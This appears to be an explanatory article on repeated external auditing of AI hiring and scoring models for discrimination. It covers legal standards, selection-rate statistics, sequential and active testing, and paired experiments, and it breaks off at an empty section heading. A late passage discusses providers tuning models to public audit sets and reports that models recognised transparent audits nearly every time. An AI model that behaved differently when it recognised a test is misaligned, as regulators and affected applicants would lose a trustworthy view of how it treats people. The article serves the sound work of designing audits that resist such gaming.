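# Repeated external auditing of deployed AI models for discrimination, and its limits

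## What it means to audit a fixed model for discrimination

Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use AI models to score, rank and filter people. A discrimination audit tests whether such a model disadvantages people because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected characteristic. People who share such a characteristic form a protected group. The auditor sends the model a collection of inputs (the audit set) and studies the outputs, sometimes along with the training data or records of past decisions. In an external audit, the auditor is neither the provider, which builds or supplies the model, nor the deployer, which uses it on people.

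*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm takes part in the decision. Someone who suspects a hiring manager of bias has to infer the manager's reasons. The manager may lie, and psychological research suggests that people often do not know why they chose as they did. With an algorithm, an auditor can experiment directly by changing one feature of the applicant, running the case again and checking whether the result changes.

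A paired test compares how two cases are treated when they match except for a signal of a protected characteristic. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent matched résumés under different names to many employers and found fewer call-backs for typically African-American names. Such a test reveals a pattern across many employers but little about any single one, because the same manager can't meet the same applicant twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with no memory of the first meeting. An auditor testing a model can run thousands of pairs through that one system.

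Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from the code alone what an algorithm will do, and that an auditor has to run it to find out. The auditor's task is to find out what produced an observed gap, such as a difference in hiring rates between men and women. The cause may lie in the algorithm's design, in its data, or in differences between the groups that existed before anyone applied.

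According to the paper, these benefits arise only if the law requires organisations to store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and to open these to examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, the paper warns, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), a shorter restatement by the same authors, keeps the condition and adds that algorithms as organisations apply them today can increase the risk of discrimination. Outside auditors seldom have all of this access, so the practical question is how much of the benefit remains with less.

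### The model and the system around it

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two algorithms that people often confuse. The "trainer" takes records of past cases and produces the "screener", which scores new ones. In hiring, the trainer might take data on a firm's past workers, including each one's performance, and the screener would then predict how new applicants would perform. People make the important choices when they build the trainer: which outcome to predict, which facts about people to supply, and which past cases to learn from. If a police department chooses to predict arrest numbers, for example, the screener will favour applicants who resemble officers with many arrests over those who resemble officers with a good rapport with residents. Once developers have made these choices, the trainer produces the screener more or less mechanically.

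An auditor who can only query the screener may find a disparity without being able to tell which of the developers' choices caused it. With the training data and the developers' specification, the auditor can train a second model from the same starting point. If that model predicts the intended outcome much better than the firm's model does, the firm either did poor work or built in something it did not disclose.

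A frozen model is a trained model whose parameters (the numbers that training sets) and settings stay fixed, so an auditor can test it again under the same conditions. If the auditor asks the what-if question by changing one input and nothing else, any systematic change in the output comes from that input. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same query can produce different answers even when the parameters are fixed, and an auditor may have to repeat it many times and compare rates. The 2019 paper deals with algorithms that predict a defined outcome, such as sales or loan repayment, and says that other kinds need their own analysis. A general-purpose language model that reads résumés was not built to predict performance in any particular job. The what-if question still applies to it, but whether the developers chose a suitable outcome has no straightforward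 answer.

The model is also only one part of what a person encounters. A deployer may write instructions for it, connect it to data feeds, set the score an applicant must reach, and have staff review the results. Each of these can create or remove a disparity while the model stays the same. Staff who override the model reintroduce the ambiguity of human judgment, although Kleinberg and colleagues point out that good records would at least reveal each override.

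Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, divide an audit into data, model and deployment. They imagine an insurer whose customers complain about high premiums. An auditor submits test applications and confirms that people in certain parts of town get higher quotes. The auditor discovers why only after getting access to the insurer's systems. The model relies on old data, from a time when many young drivers lived in those areas and reported more accidents.

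### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two forms of discrimination, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on discrimination at work, covers both. The Supreme Court summarised them in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats people differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that was not intended to discriminate disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer cannot justify it.

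Two hypothetical cases from Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difference. In one, a firm wants managers who will stay, and its algorithm favors men because the firm's data show that women leave sooner on average. This is disparate treatment, even if the statistic is accurate. In the other, a state government's algorithm favors graduates of prestigious universities because they have done best in the past, and this disadvantages African-American applicants. The state then has to justify favoring those graduates.

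A paired test is mainly relevant to disparate treatment. The auditor changes the sex field in an application, or the name at the top of a résumé, and nothing else. If the score changes, the signal of sex or race made the difference, which is close to what Title VII means by a decision "because of" a protected characteristic. The test does not show intent, because a model has no motive. A court that wants to find one has to look at the people who built or chose the model.

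A paired test can miss some forms of discrimination. A model that never receives a person's race may still rely on a proxy that correlates with race, such as neighbourhood or high school. Changing the race field, or even the name, will then have no effect, although the model gives one group lower scores overall. To detect this, the auditor has to compare the scores of whole groups, which is the test for disparate impact. That comparison needs an audit set that resembles the people the deployer assesses. A set of invented résumés, all equally strong, would hide the proxy effect.

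A positive result does not always mean that the protected group is worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a firm whose managers rate men's work informatively but give women the lowest rating regardless of merit. A model without access to sex uses the ratings in the same way for everyone and so underestimates the women. A model with access to sex can learn to disregard the ratings for women, which makes its predictions for them more accurate. A paired test of this second model would show an effect of sex that favours women. It is uncertain whether the law permits such use of a protected characteristic, but an auditor should report the direction of an effect as well as its existence.

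### Measuring a disparity

Three quantities recur in audits for disparate impact. The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome. The impact ratio compares a group's rate with that of the most selected group, and the demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates:

- selection rate of group A = people selected from A ÷ people assessed from A
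- impact ratio of group A = selection rate of A ÷ highest selection rate of any group
- demographic parity gap between A and B = selection rate of A − selection rate of B

Suppose an employer assesses 100 men and 100 women, and selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, and the gap is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

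The figure of 0.8 matters because of the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, adopted the Guidelines in 1978 with three other federal agencies. Under the rule, these agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so it is not below the threshold. If the employer had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below it. The rule applies to race, sex and ethnic groups, and the Guidelines do not cover age or disability.

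The impact ratio and the gap in selection rates can give quite different impressions. An employer that selects 50% of men and 40% of women has a ratio of 0.8 and a gap of 10 points. One that selects 5% of men and 4% of women has the same ratio, but a gap of only one point. One that selects 95% of men and 85% of women has a 10-point gap and a higher ratio of 0.89, yet it rejects women three times as often as men. Readers can't tell these cases apart if an audit reports only one number, so it is better to publish the selection rates themselves.

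Both measures also depend on the deployer's settings. Suppose the 50 men and 40 women in the first example were those who scored at least 70, and that 20 of the men and 12 of the women scored at least 80. If the employer raises the cut-off from 70 to 80, the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while the gap narrows from 10 points to 8, even though the model and its scores have not changed. An auditor who tests the model without knowing the cut-off cannot determine the impact ratio in practice.

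### Why a disparity is not yet unlawful

The Guidelines treat the four-fifths rule as a rough guide. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruitment drive made the pool of applicants unusual. In the example above, a 10-point gap between two groups of 100 could well be due to chance. Under the Guidelines, if the selection process as a whole has no adverse impact, federal agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine each component, so they may never notice a skewed model within it.

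Even a large and reliable disparity is only the beginning of a legal case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, sets out the statute's three steps. The complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

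*Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which established this kind of liability, shows why justification matters. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, applies the same reasoning to AI and argues that what matters about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

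An outsider who can only query a model is poorly placed to judge whether a disparity in its results is justified. One way to justify a selection procedure under the Guidelines is a study showing that its results predict, or correlate with, important elements of job performance, and the employer holds the data for such a study. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if groups really differ in the qualities that a model measures, perhaps because of unequal schooling, then any well-calibrated model will score them differently. The cause may be a serious injustice and still lie outside the model. Access to both the model and the performance data would help an auditor measure the disparity, and also assess whether business necessity justifies it and whether a workable alternative exists. The auditor could produce several rankings of the same applicants, each with a different level of disparity, and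 estimate how much the employer would lose in sales or output under each.

A deployer that reacts to a disparity too quickly can also break the law. In *Ricci*, the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact.

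The law in this area is now in dispute. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing rules might apply to AI selection tools. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026 takes a much narrower view of those rules. It treats disparate impact as a means of exposing probable intentional discrimination, presumes that selection procedures are job-related, and concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. In 2019, Kleinberg and colleagues described this rationale for disparate impact alongside a competing one, under which the law aims to end the subordination of certain groups and the employer's motive is irrelevant. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of federal equal employment agencies reject the opinion. They argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions allow both parts of Title VII to operate as written, and that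 the Justice Department relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined.

By October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda, as described in the National Law Review that summer, projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would not repeal the three steps, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. It also would not change how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines, according to the EEOC's summary of the plan, quoted in the National Law Review. Other federal bodies that adopted the four-fifths threshold would therefore keep it unless they withdrew it too, but an auditor could no longer cite it as the EEOC's standard.

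### Who pays, who chooses the test and who may publish

Much of what an audit can establish depends on the relationship between the auditor and the organisation under audit.

| Type of audit | Who pays | Who chooses the test | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The provider or deployer | The provider or deployer | The provider or deployer |
| Commissioned | The provider or deployer, as client | Client and auditor, by agreement | Often only the client, under a confidentiality agreement |
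| Legally required | Often the organisation under audit | The law in outline, the auditor in detail | Depends on the law |
| Uninvited | The auditor or its funders | The auditor | The auditor |

Internal auditors have the best access and can intervene before a model reaches the public. Farley and Lansang cite Amazon, where an internal review in 2015 halted a discriminatory résumé-screening system. But a company that audits itself can choose standards it already meets and keep bad results private. Some companies would rather not learn about problems at all. Cathy O'Neil, who founded the auditing firm ORCAA, has said that she most often loses work because lawyers fear an audit will find a problem that the client cannot fix and can no longer plausibly deny knowing about.

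Commissioned auditors are more independent, but they too have a reason to please the client, because the client decides whether to hire them again. The client may also release only the favorable findings. Critics attacked the hiring-software company HireVue for doing this. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have carried out audits under New York City's law on hiring tools, reports that most audits remain unpublished, often because of confidentiality agreements.

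A legal requirement can correct some of this by specifying what the auditor must test and what must be made public. According to the same paper, most laws and proposals have addressed the auditor's independence in more detail than procedure, and many do not require publication. The law may also leave open who runs the test. The auditor may test the system, which the paper calls direct assessment, or review evidence from the organisation's own tests, which it calls indirect verification. Indirect verification costs less on a large scale but carries a greater risk of rubber-stamping.

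Uninvited auditors, mostly researchers and journalists, choose their own questions and publish what they find. They usually work from outside, without the training data, and the company can obstruct them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits*, like earlier scholarship it follows, doubts that tests without adequate access are audits in the conventional sense, but accepts that they can expose flaws in systems already in use. This definition of an audit seems too strict for discrimination, because a well-designed paired test can show that a signal of race changes a model's output, whoever runs it and whether or not the provider agreed.

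### Conditions for repeated testing

Repeated testing can work as Kleinberg and colleagues describe only if four conditions hold at once. One is that the auditor has enough informative queries. An auditor who tests ten thousand variations on one résumé learns a lot about how the model treats that résumé but very little about how it treats the range of people who apply. Small disparities also take far more cases to detect than large ones.

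The auditor also needs enough access to answer the audit's question. Black-box access, which only lets the auditor send inputs to a model and see its outputs, is enough for a paired test. To calculate the impact ratio in use, the auditor also needs the deployer's cut-off and the records of real applicants, which black-box access does not provide.

The model tested must be the same as the model in use, with the same instructions and settings, for as long as anyone relies on the result. But a model that never changes can go out of date. Kleinberg and colleagues borrow the term "zombie predictions" for the output of algorithms that are based on old data and no longer fit current conditions. Updating the model fixes this problem, but the auditor then has to test it again.

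Finally, someone has to act on the result. The deployer can correct the system or stop using it, and a regulator or court can force the deployer to do so. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* warns that audited organisations have little incentive to change without public pressure or enforcement.

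## What repeated queries can establish statistically

In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur treat an audit by repeated queries as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a null hypothesis, such as that the model selects men and women at the same rate, and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely were it true. They compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. How much an auditor can establish with a thousand queries depends on what the auditor changes from one query to the next.

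### Repeating a query and adding a case

A deterministic model always returns the same output for the same input, so repeating a query adds no information. If the outputs are random, as they usually are with language models, an auditor can repeat the query to estimate the probability of each output. If a model recommends an applicant in 70 of 100 runs, the estimated probability of a recommendation is 0.7, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.05. That estimate may be what an auditor needs when one rejected applicant complains. To learn how either kind of model treats other applicants, the auditor needs new inputs.

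To estimate how often a model selects members of a group, an auditor can submit m inputs k times each and average the results. The variance of that average, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts:

- variance = between-input variance ÷ m + within-input variance ÷ (m × k)

The between-input variance measures how much the probability of selection differs across applications, and the within-input variance measures how much the answers to a single application differ. A deterministic model has zero within-input variance, so the formula no longer depends on k.

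Take a model that selects half of the applications with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, each application lies 0.4 away from it, and the between-input variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The within-input variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An auditor with 1,000 queries could divide them in several ways:

| Inputs (m) | Repeats of each (k) | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
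| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00025 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00169 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01609 | 12.7 points |

With only 100 inputs, even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of 4 points. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the general rule that one response per prompt is best when the total number of responses is fixed and new prompts take no extra resources. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives a formula for how much information repeats provide. If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same prompt, k answers to that prompt provide as much information as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent answers. In the example, ρ is 0.16 ÷ 0.25 = 0.64, so ten answers about one applicant provide about as much information as one and a half independent answers.

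A new input can cost far more than a query, for example when it is a realistic job application that a specialist has checked. The best number of queries per input is the square root of [(within-input variance ÷ between-input variance) × (cost of an input ÷ cost of a query)]. On coding tests, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a variance ratio of 0.28, so repetition is worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. In the hiring example the ratio is 0.56. If an application costs 100 times as much as a query, the auditor should submit each one seven or eight times.

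An auditor who treats several answers about the same case as independent will overstate the evidence. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit with about two billion data points. Almost any difference would look significant at that size, so the paper averages the scores for each entity before testing and uses the number of entities as the sample size. Related test items cause the same problem. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), standard errors that allow for such clusters can be more than three times as large as those that ignore them. A threefold difference means that the auditor effectively has only a ninth as many independent cases as the raw count suggests. Résumés made from one template form a cluster, and so do queries that share one wording. *BiAxisBias* (2026) measured an instability of 10.5% across three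 wordings, compared with 6.3% between identical calls.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Before collecting data, an auditor has to choose two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the probability of a false alarm when the model in fact selects both groups at the same rate. The power, often 80%, is the probability of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists. For selection rates p and q, and one independent answer per case, the standard formula at these levels is:

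- cases per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

An auditor needs about 385 cases per group to distinguish a 50% rate from a 40% rate. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample, so distinguishing 50% from 45% takes about 1,562 cases per group. With only 100 men and 100 women, the auditor would detect a true gap of 50% against 40% about 30% of the time.

Low selection rates make the four-fifths rule especially hard to test. Rates of 5% and 4% have the same impact ratio as 50% and 40%, but distinguishing 5% from 4% takes about 6,740 cases per group. An employer that interviews 5% of applicants may never have that many applicants in each group.

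A result that shows no significant gap means little unless the auditor also reports how small a gap the test could have detected. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which concerns tests of a model's internal representations, advises auditors to set the smallest effect of interest in advance and to report a negative result from too small a sample as underpowered. Auditors can also plant a disparity of known size and check whether the test detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this in a study of 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Because their measurements tracked the planted disparities, the negative result puts a limit on how large any real effect could be.

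### Small groups, intersections and matched pairs

An auditor who cannot choose how many applicants come from each group needs a larger total sample when one group is small. Suppose that a group makes up 5% of applicants and the model selects 40% of its members and 50% of everyone else. To detect the gap, the auditor needs about 200 members of the group, which means collecting about 4,000 applicants. An auditor who could choose equal numbers from the group and from everyone else would need 770 in total.

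Auditing combinations of traits, such as sex and ethnicity, increases the number of groups to compare. Two sexes and five ethnic groups make ten combinations, which require 3,850 cases at 385 each. Ten combinations also form 45 pairs, and an auditor who tests every pair at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms from a fair model. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the requirement to about 825 cases per combination, or 8,250 in total. Adding two age bands would double the combinations to 20 and raise the number of pairs to 190.

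An auditor who looks only at the worst-off group can still mistake chance for discrimination. If a model selects ten groups at exactly 50% each and the auditor has 100 cases per group, chance will typically put the lowest observed rate near 42% and the highest near 58%. Dividing the lowest by the highest gives an impact ratio of about 0.73, below the four-fifths threshold. An auditor who finds the worst-off group by comparing them all should confirm the gap on new cases from that group.

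Matched pairs can considerably reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. Much of the variation in an ordinary comparison comes from differences between applicants, and the auditor removes it by submitting each application twice, once under each name. The test then depends on how often the two decisions differ. If the model favours the first name in 11% of pairs and the second in 1%, the gap is 10 points, and the auditor needs about 87 pairs (174 queries) instead of the 770 queries needed with two separate groups. The advantage shrinks when outputs are highly random, because the two decisions in a pair then often differ by chance. A paired test can miss proxy effects, so the auditor still needs the larger comparison of real groups to detect them.

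### The cost of looking again

Each repeated test of a deployed model is another chance for a false alarm. If an auditor tests a fair model every month with fresh cases, at the 5% level each time, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% after one year and 71% after two. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor sends the same audit set to a frozen deterministic model every month, all twelve results will be identical, so the probability of a false alarm stays at 5% and the eleven repeats add no information.

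An auditor who knows there will be twelve tests can divide the 5% among them. Each test then needs about 670 cases per group to keep its power, up from 385. Continuous monitoring, however, has no fixed number of tests. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) examined two ways to handle this with ordinary methods. One is to test each new batch of data at the same significance level until a result is significant, which produced far too many false alarms in the paper's experiments. The other is to halve the significance level with every batch. That controls false alarms as long as conditions are stable, but the test soon becomes very insensitive, because by the twelfth batch the level has fallen from 5% to about 0.001%.

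### Testing by betting

A sequential test stays valid however often the auditor checks the results, and the auditor may stop at any moment. Chugg and colleagues explain theirs through an imaginary sceptic who bets that the model is unfair:

1. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each round, she chooses a number λ between −1 and 1, using only the results so far. The sign of λ is her guess about which group the model favours, and its size is her stake.
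3. The auditor draws one case at random from each group and obtains the model's two outputs, for example 1 for selected and 0 for rejected.
4. The auditor multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ × (output for the first group − output for the second).
5. If her wealth reaches 1 ÷ α, where α is the permitted rate of false alarms, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the model is fair. At 5% the threshold is 20.

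With λ = 0.2, a round in which the model selects the man and rejects the woman raises the auditor's wealth by 20%. The reverse result lowers it by 20%, and two equal decisions leave it unchanged. If the model selects both groups at the same rate, gains and losses balance on average whatever she bets. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. Because this limit covers every round, the auditor can check her wealth after each one without raising the probability of a false positive above one in twenty.

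If the model selects 50% of men and 40% of women, a man wins a round with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and a woman with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The best constant stake is then 0.2, and a sceptic who knew this would reach 20 after about 300 rounds (600 queries) on average. The fixed test above needs 770 queries and still misses the gap one time in five. A real auditor does not know the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after each round, which takes longer. They prove that the expected number of rounds is at most proportional to (1 ÷ gap²) × log(1 ÷ (gap² × α)), so small gaps take many queries to detect here too.

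The auditor can also allow a tolerance, for example by objecting only to gaps above 5 points. The sceptic then plays two games, one for each direction, and subtracts the tolerance from the difference in every round. The auditor rejects if either wealth reaches 40. The expected duration depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a gap of 10 points and a tolerance of 5, the game takes roughly four times as long as with no tolerance. An auditor who knows how likely each case was to enter the data can also reweight cases that an organisation collected for another purpose. The guarantee also holds when the model or the population changes during the audit.

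On credit, census and health insurance data, the betting test stayed within the permitted false-alarm rate and usually stopped sooner than alternatives with the same rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on the same family of methods for audits in which the auditor chooses cases during the audit. *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025) applies sequential testing to the four-fifths rule, using techniques from election audits.

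The basic betting test can show that a model is unfair but not that it is fair. If the sceptic's wealth is still near 1 when the budget runs out, the auditor has failed to show unfairness, but a small gap may remain undetected. A regulator who wants to certify compliance needs a test that can also show fairness.

### Stopping with limited access

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes such a test, with a tolerance of 5 points. After each query, the auditor compares two explanations of all the answers so far: the best-fitting one with a gap above 5 points and the best-fitting one with a gap of 5 points or less. If the first makes the answers at least 16 times as likely as the second does, the auditor declares a violation. If it makes them about a fifth as likely or less, the auditor declares compliance. Otherwise the audit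 continues. If it reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of cases without a decision, the result is inconclusive.

The authors tested small neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and compared men with women. They ran each audit 20 times with three kinds of access: to decisions only, to the model's probability scores, and to its logits, the raw numbers that it converts into probabilities. The average number of queries before the audit of the demographic parity gap stopped was:

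| Data | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California census survey | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| Adult, a standard income dataset | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |

Using logits reduced the number of queries needed on the census data by about two thirds, but part of that reduction may come from running an easier test. With scores or logits, the auditor tests the gap between the groups' averages against a separate threshold, and two groups can differ in average score by more or less than they differ in decisions.

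Early stopping also reduced accuracy. Using only the model's decisions, the sequential test found the violation in the census model in 75% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest. A fixed test with 4,000 queries was correct in every run. The hardest cases involved equal opportunity, which compares selection rates only among people who truly have the favourable outcome, in this case a high income. On the Adult data, the true gaps were 7.5 and 8.2 points, fairly close to the tolerance, and the decision-only audits were inconclusive in 80% and 70% of runs, respectively. Using scores and logits did not consistently improve these results.

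Pitsiorlas and colleagues took their stopping thresholds from a simpler kind of test and don't claim exact error rates for them. In one setting, their test wrongly rejected a compliant model in 10% of runs. Chugg and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms, so their method is safer for supporting an accusation. With either method, a regulator will still find it hard to judge a model whose gap is close to the legal limit.

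### Choosing the most informative queries

An auditor who draws cases at random needs a number of queries proportional to 1 ÷ ε² to estimate a demographic parity gap with an error of at most ε, however complex the model is. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) shows that an auditor who knows what kind of model it is can sometimes reach the same accuracy with far fewer queries.

The auditor begins with every model of that kind as a candidate. Each answer eliminates the candidates that would have answered differently, and the auditor picks the next query to reduce uncertainty about the gap. Once all remaining candidates have gaps within 2ε of one another, the auditor can use the midpoint of their range to estimate the gap to within ε, without identifying the model itself.

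A linear model, which adds up weighted features of an applicant and selects those above a cut-off, is the clearest example. The auditor varies one feature at a time and searches for the value at which the decision flips. If each group's features follow a known bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the auditor can calculate both groups' selection rates from these values. The number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, d. Using either this method or random sampling, whichever needs fewer queries, takes about min(d, 1 ÷ ε²) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors.

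Those factors matter in practice. For 20 features and an error of 1 point, the paper's formulas give about 1,200 queries, while random sampling needs about 38,000 for a 95% margin of the same size. For an error of 5 points, the figures are about 1,050 and 1,540, so most of the saving is gone. Some of the queries also describe applicants with unrealistically extreme values, which a deployed product might refuse to process.

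The assumptions are demanding, because the auditor has to know the class of models, the distribution of applicants and the group of each case, and the model has to answer consistently. Yan and Zhang also prove that, for sufficiently flexible classes, no method can improve much on random sampling in the worst case. This is discouraging for audits of language models, because large neural networks are very flexible. Their experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear method, on criminal-risk and student-performance data, and allowed 20 to 120 queries. The two active methods they tried generally had smaller errors than random sampling, but neither was always better than the other.

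Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, extend active auditing to any number of groups and look for the largest gap between any two. Each query contains one person from every group. The auditor learns only how the decisions compare, for example that the model selected the first person and rejected the third. It uses the results to eliminate candidate rules for these comparisons. If all remaining candidates agree about a set of people, the auditor skips it.

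The number of queries depends on the complexity of the possible comparison rules, measured by D. The auditor draws a number of sets of people on the order of (D + log(4 ÷ δ)) ÷ ε, where ε is now the permitted error of the learned rule and δ is the probability of failure. If D is 10 and ε and δ are both 5%, this comes to about 290 sets, and the auditor queries only those on which the candidate rules disagree. The guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates and the auditor has a representative pool of people from each group.

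Ajarra and Basu tested the method on criminal-risk data with two groups, German credit data with four, and student data. After 1,000 queries, it generally had a much smaller error than direct sampling, although reconstructing the whole model could bring the error to almost zero when the true model was on a finite list of candidates. With four groups, 1,000 queries involve 4,000 individual decisions, so the query count understates how much data the audit needs. On the criminal-risk data, the method also had a smaller error than Yan and Zhang's, 0.00002 against 0.00005, but that difference is too small to matter to a regulator. The method is more useful to an auditor because it shows where the gaps are largest. On the criminal-risk data, for example, they were larger for non-Caucasian people with several previous arrests. Ajarra and Basu caution that such patterns do not show that a feature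 causes the gap.

The basic method relies on honest answers. A second version works even if the model owner falsifies some answers, because it queries many similar cases and takes the most common answer. If 40% of the answers are unreliable, in theory it needs about 530 queries for each query in an original set of 1,000.

### Why a public audit set wears out

All of these calculations assume that the provider built the model without regard to the audit set. If the auditor writes the set after the provider has frozen the model, the set is sound even if it is public, because the model can't change in response. But if the provider trains its next model on the published cases, or adjusts that model until the gap on them disappears, the result no longer shows how the model treats anyone else.

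Yan and Zhang give an extreme example. One group consists of 2n possible cases, and the auditor has queried n of them at random and estimated the gap accurately. If the class of models is flexible enough, the company can then switch to a model that gives the same answers on those n cases but different ones on the rest, moving the true gap by up to 50 points. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model in the class that agrees with the recorded answers must have nearly the same gap. Such an audit can require far more queries than a good estimate does. In another of their examples, a handful of random queries gives a rough estimate of the gap, but a manipulation-proof audit has to query a fixed share of the population, however large it is.

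A provider that reuses an audit set can make its results misleading without intending to cheat. For example, it might build 20 versions of a model, all of which select men 10 points more often than women, and release the one with the smallest measured gap on a public set with 385 cases per group. Each measured gap has a standard error of 3.6 points. If the chance errors of the 20 versions are independent, the released version will show a gap of about 3 points on average, although its true gap is still 10. Versions of one model usually share some of their errors, which reduces this effect, but the effect grows with the number of versions tried.

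Models may also adapt to the format of a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) examines whether models that have been exposed to many past fairness tests behave better when a prompt looks like one. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models recognised transparent audits nearly every time. This does not prove that models behave differently when they recognise an audit, but it means that an auditor can't rule this out just by putting new names into an old template.

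The usual standard errors apply again if the auditor draws new cases from the relevant population after the provider has finalized the model. The cases have to be new in substance, with different jobs, careers and layouts, or they will belong to the same cluster as the old ones. Keeping cases secret offers similar protection for longer, because a provider can't tune a model to cases it has never seen. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the cases were realistic or the comparison fair. The auditor can reduce this problem by publishing in advance how it generates cases, and releasing the cases themselves once they are out of use.

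A secret test set may stay secret only until its first use, because a provider that runs the model on its own servers can record every query. Even a provider that never sees the cases can learn from the scores if it is allowed to submit successive versions and keep the best. An auditor can reuse a small fixed set to compare successive models and base the audit's finding on cases that no earlier version has received.

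## Paired experiments on language models

Economists call a paired test with fictitious job applications a correspondence study, and the results of such studies on human employers are still the benchmark for language models. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study in Boston and Chicago, about 6.5% of applications with distinctively Black names received callbacks, compared with about 9.7% of those with distinctively white names, a rate about 50% higher.

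Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger study in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's overall result, that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a figure of 1.6 points, which comes from comparing applications to the same employer for the same kind of job.

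### From employers to models

The paired design works almost unchanged on a language model, and the comparison is cleaner because the two versions can match word for word except for the trait being tested. Researchers who study employers have to vary other details too, because a recruiter would notice two otherwise identical résumés, and they rely on chance to balance those differences.

Paired experiments cost much less on language models. For *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) paid $14.68 for about 37,000 answers from commercial services. Writing the applications remains the expensive part, and a company that retrains its model often would need new ones each time. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, use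 language models to write the résumés and their variants. They warn that if the model that adds a signal of age or disability also makes the candidate sound less qualified, the audit will measure the change in qualifications as well. They therefore generate the neutral résumés first and add the signals in a separate step.

### What the 2026 experiments found

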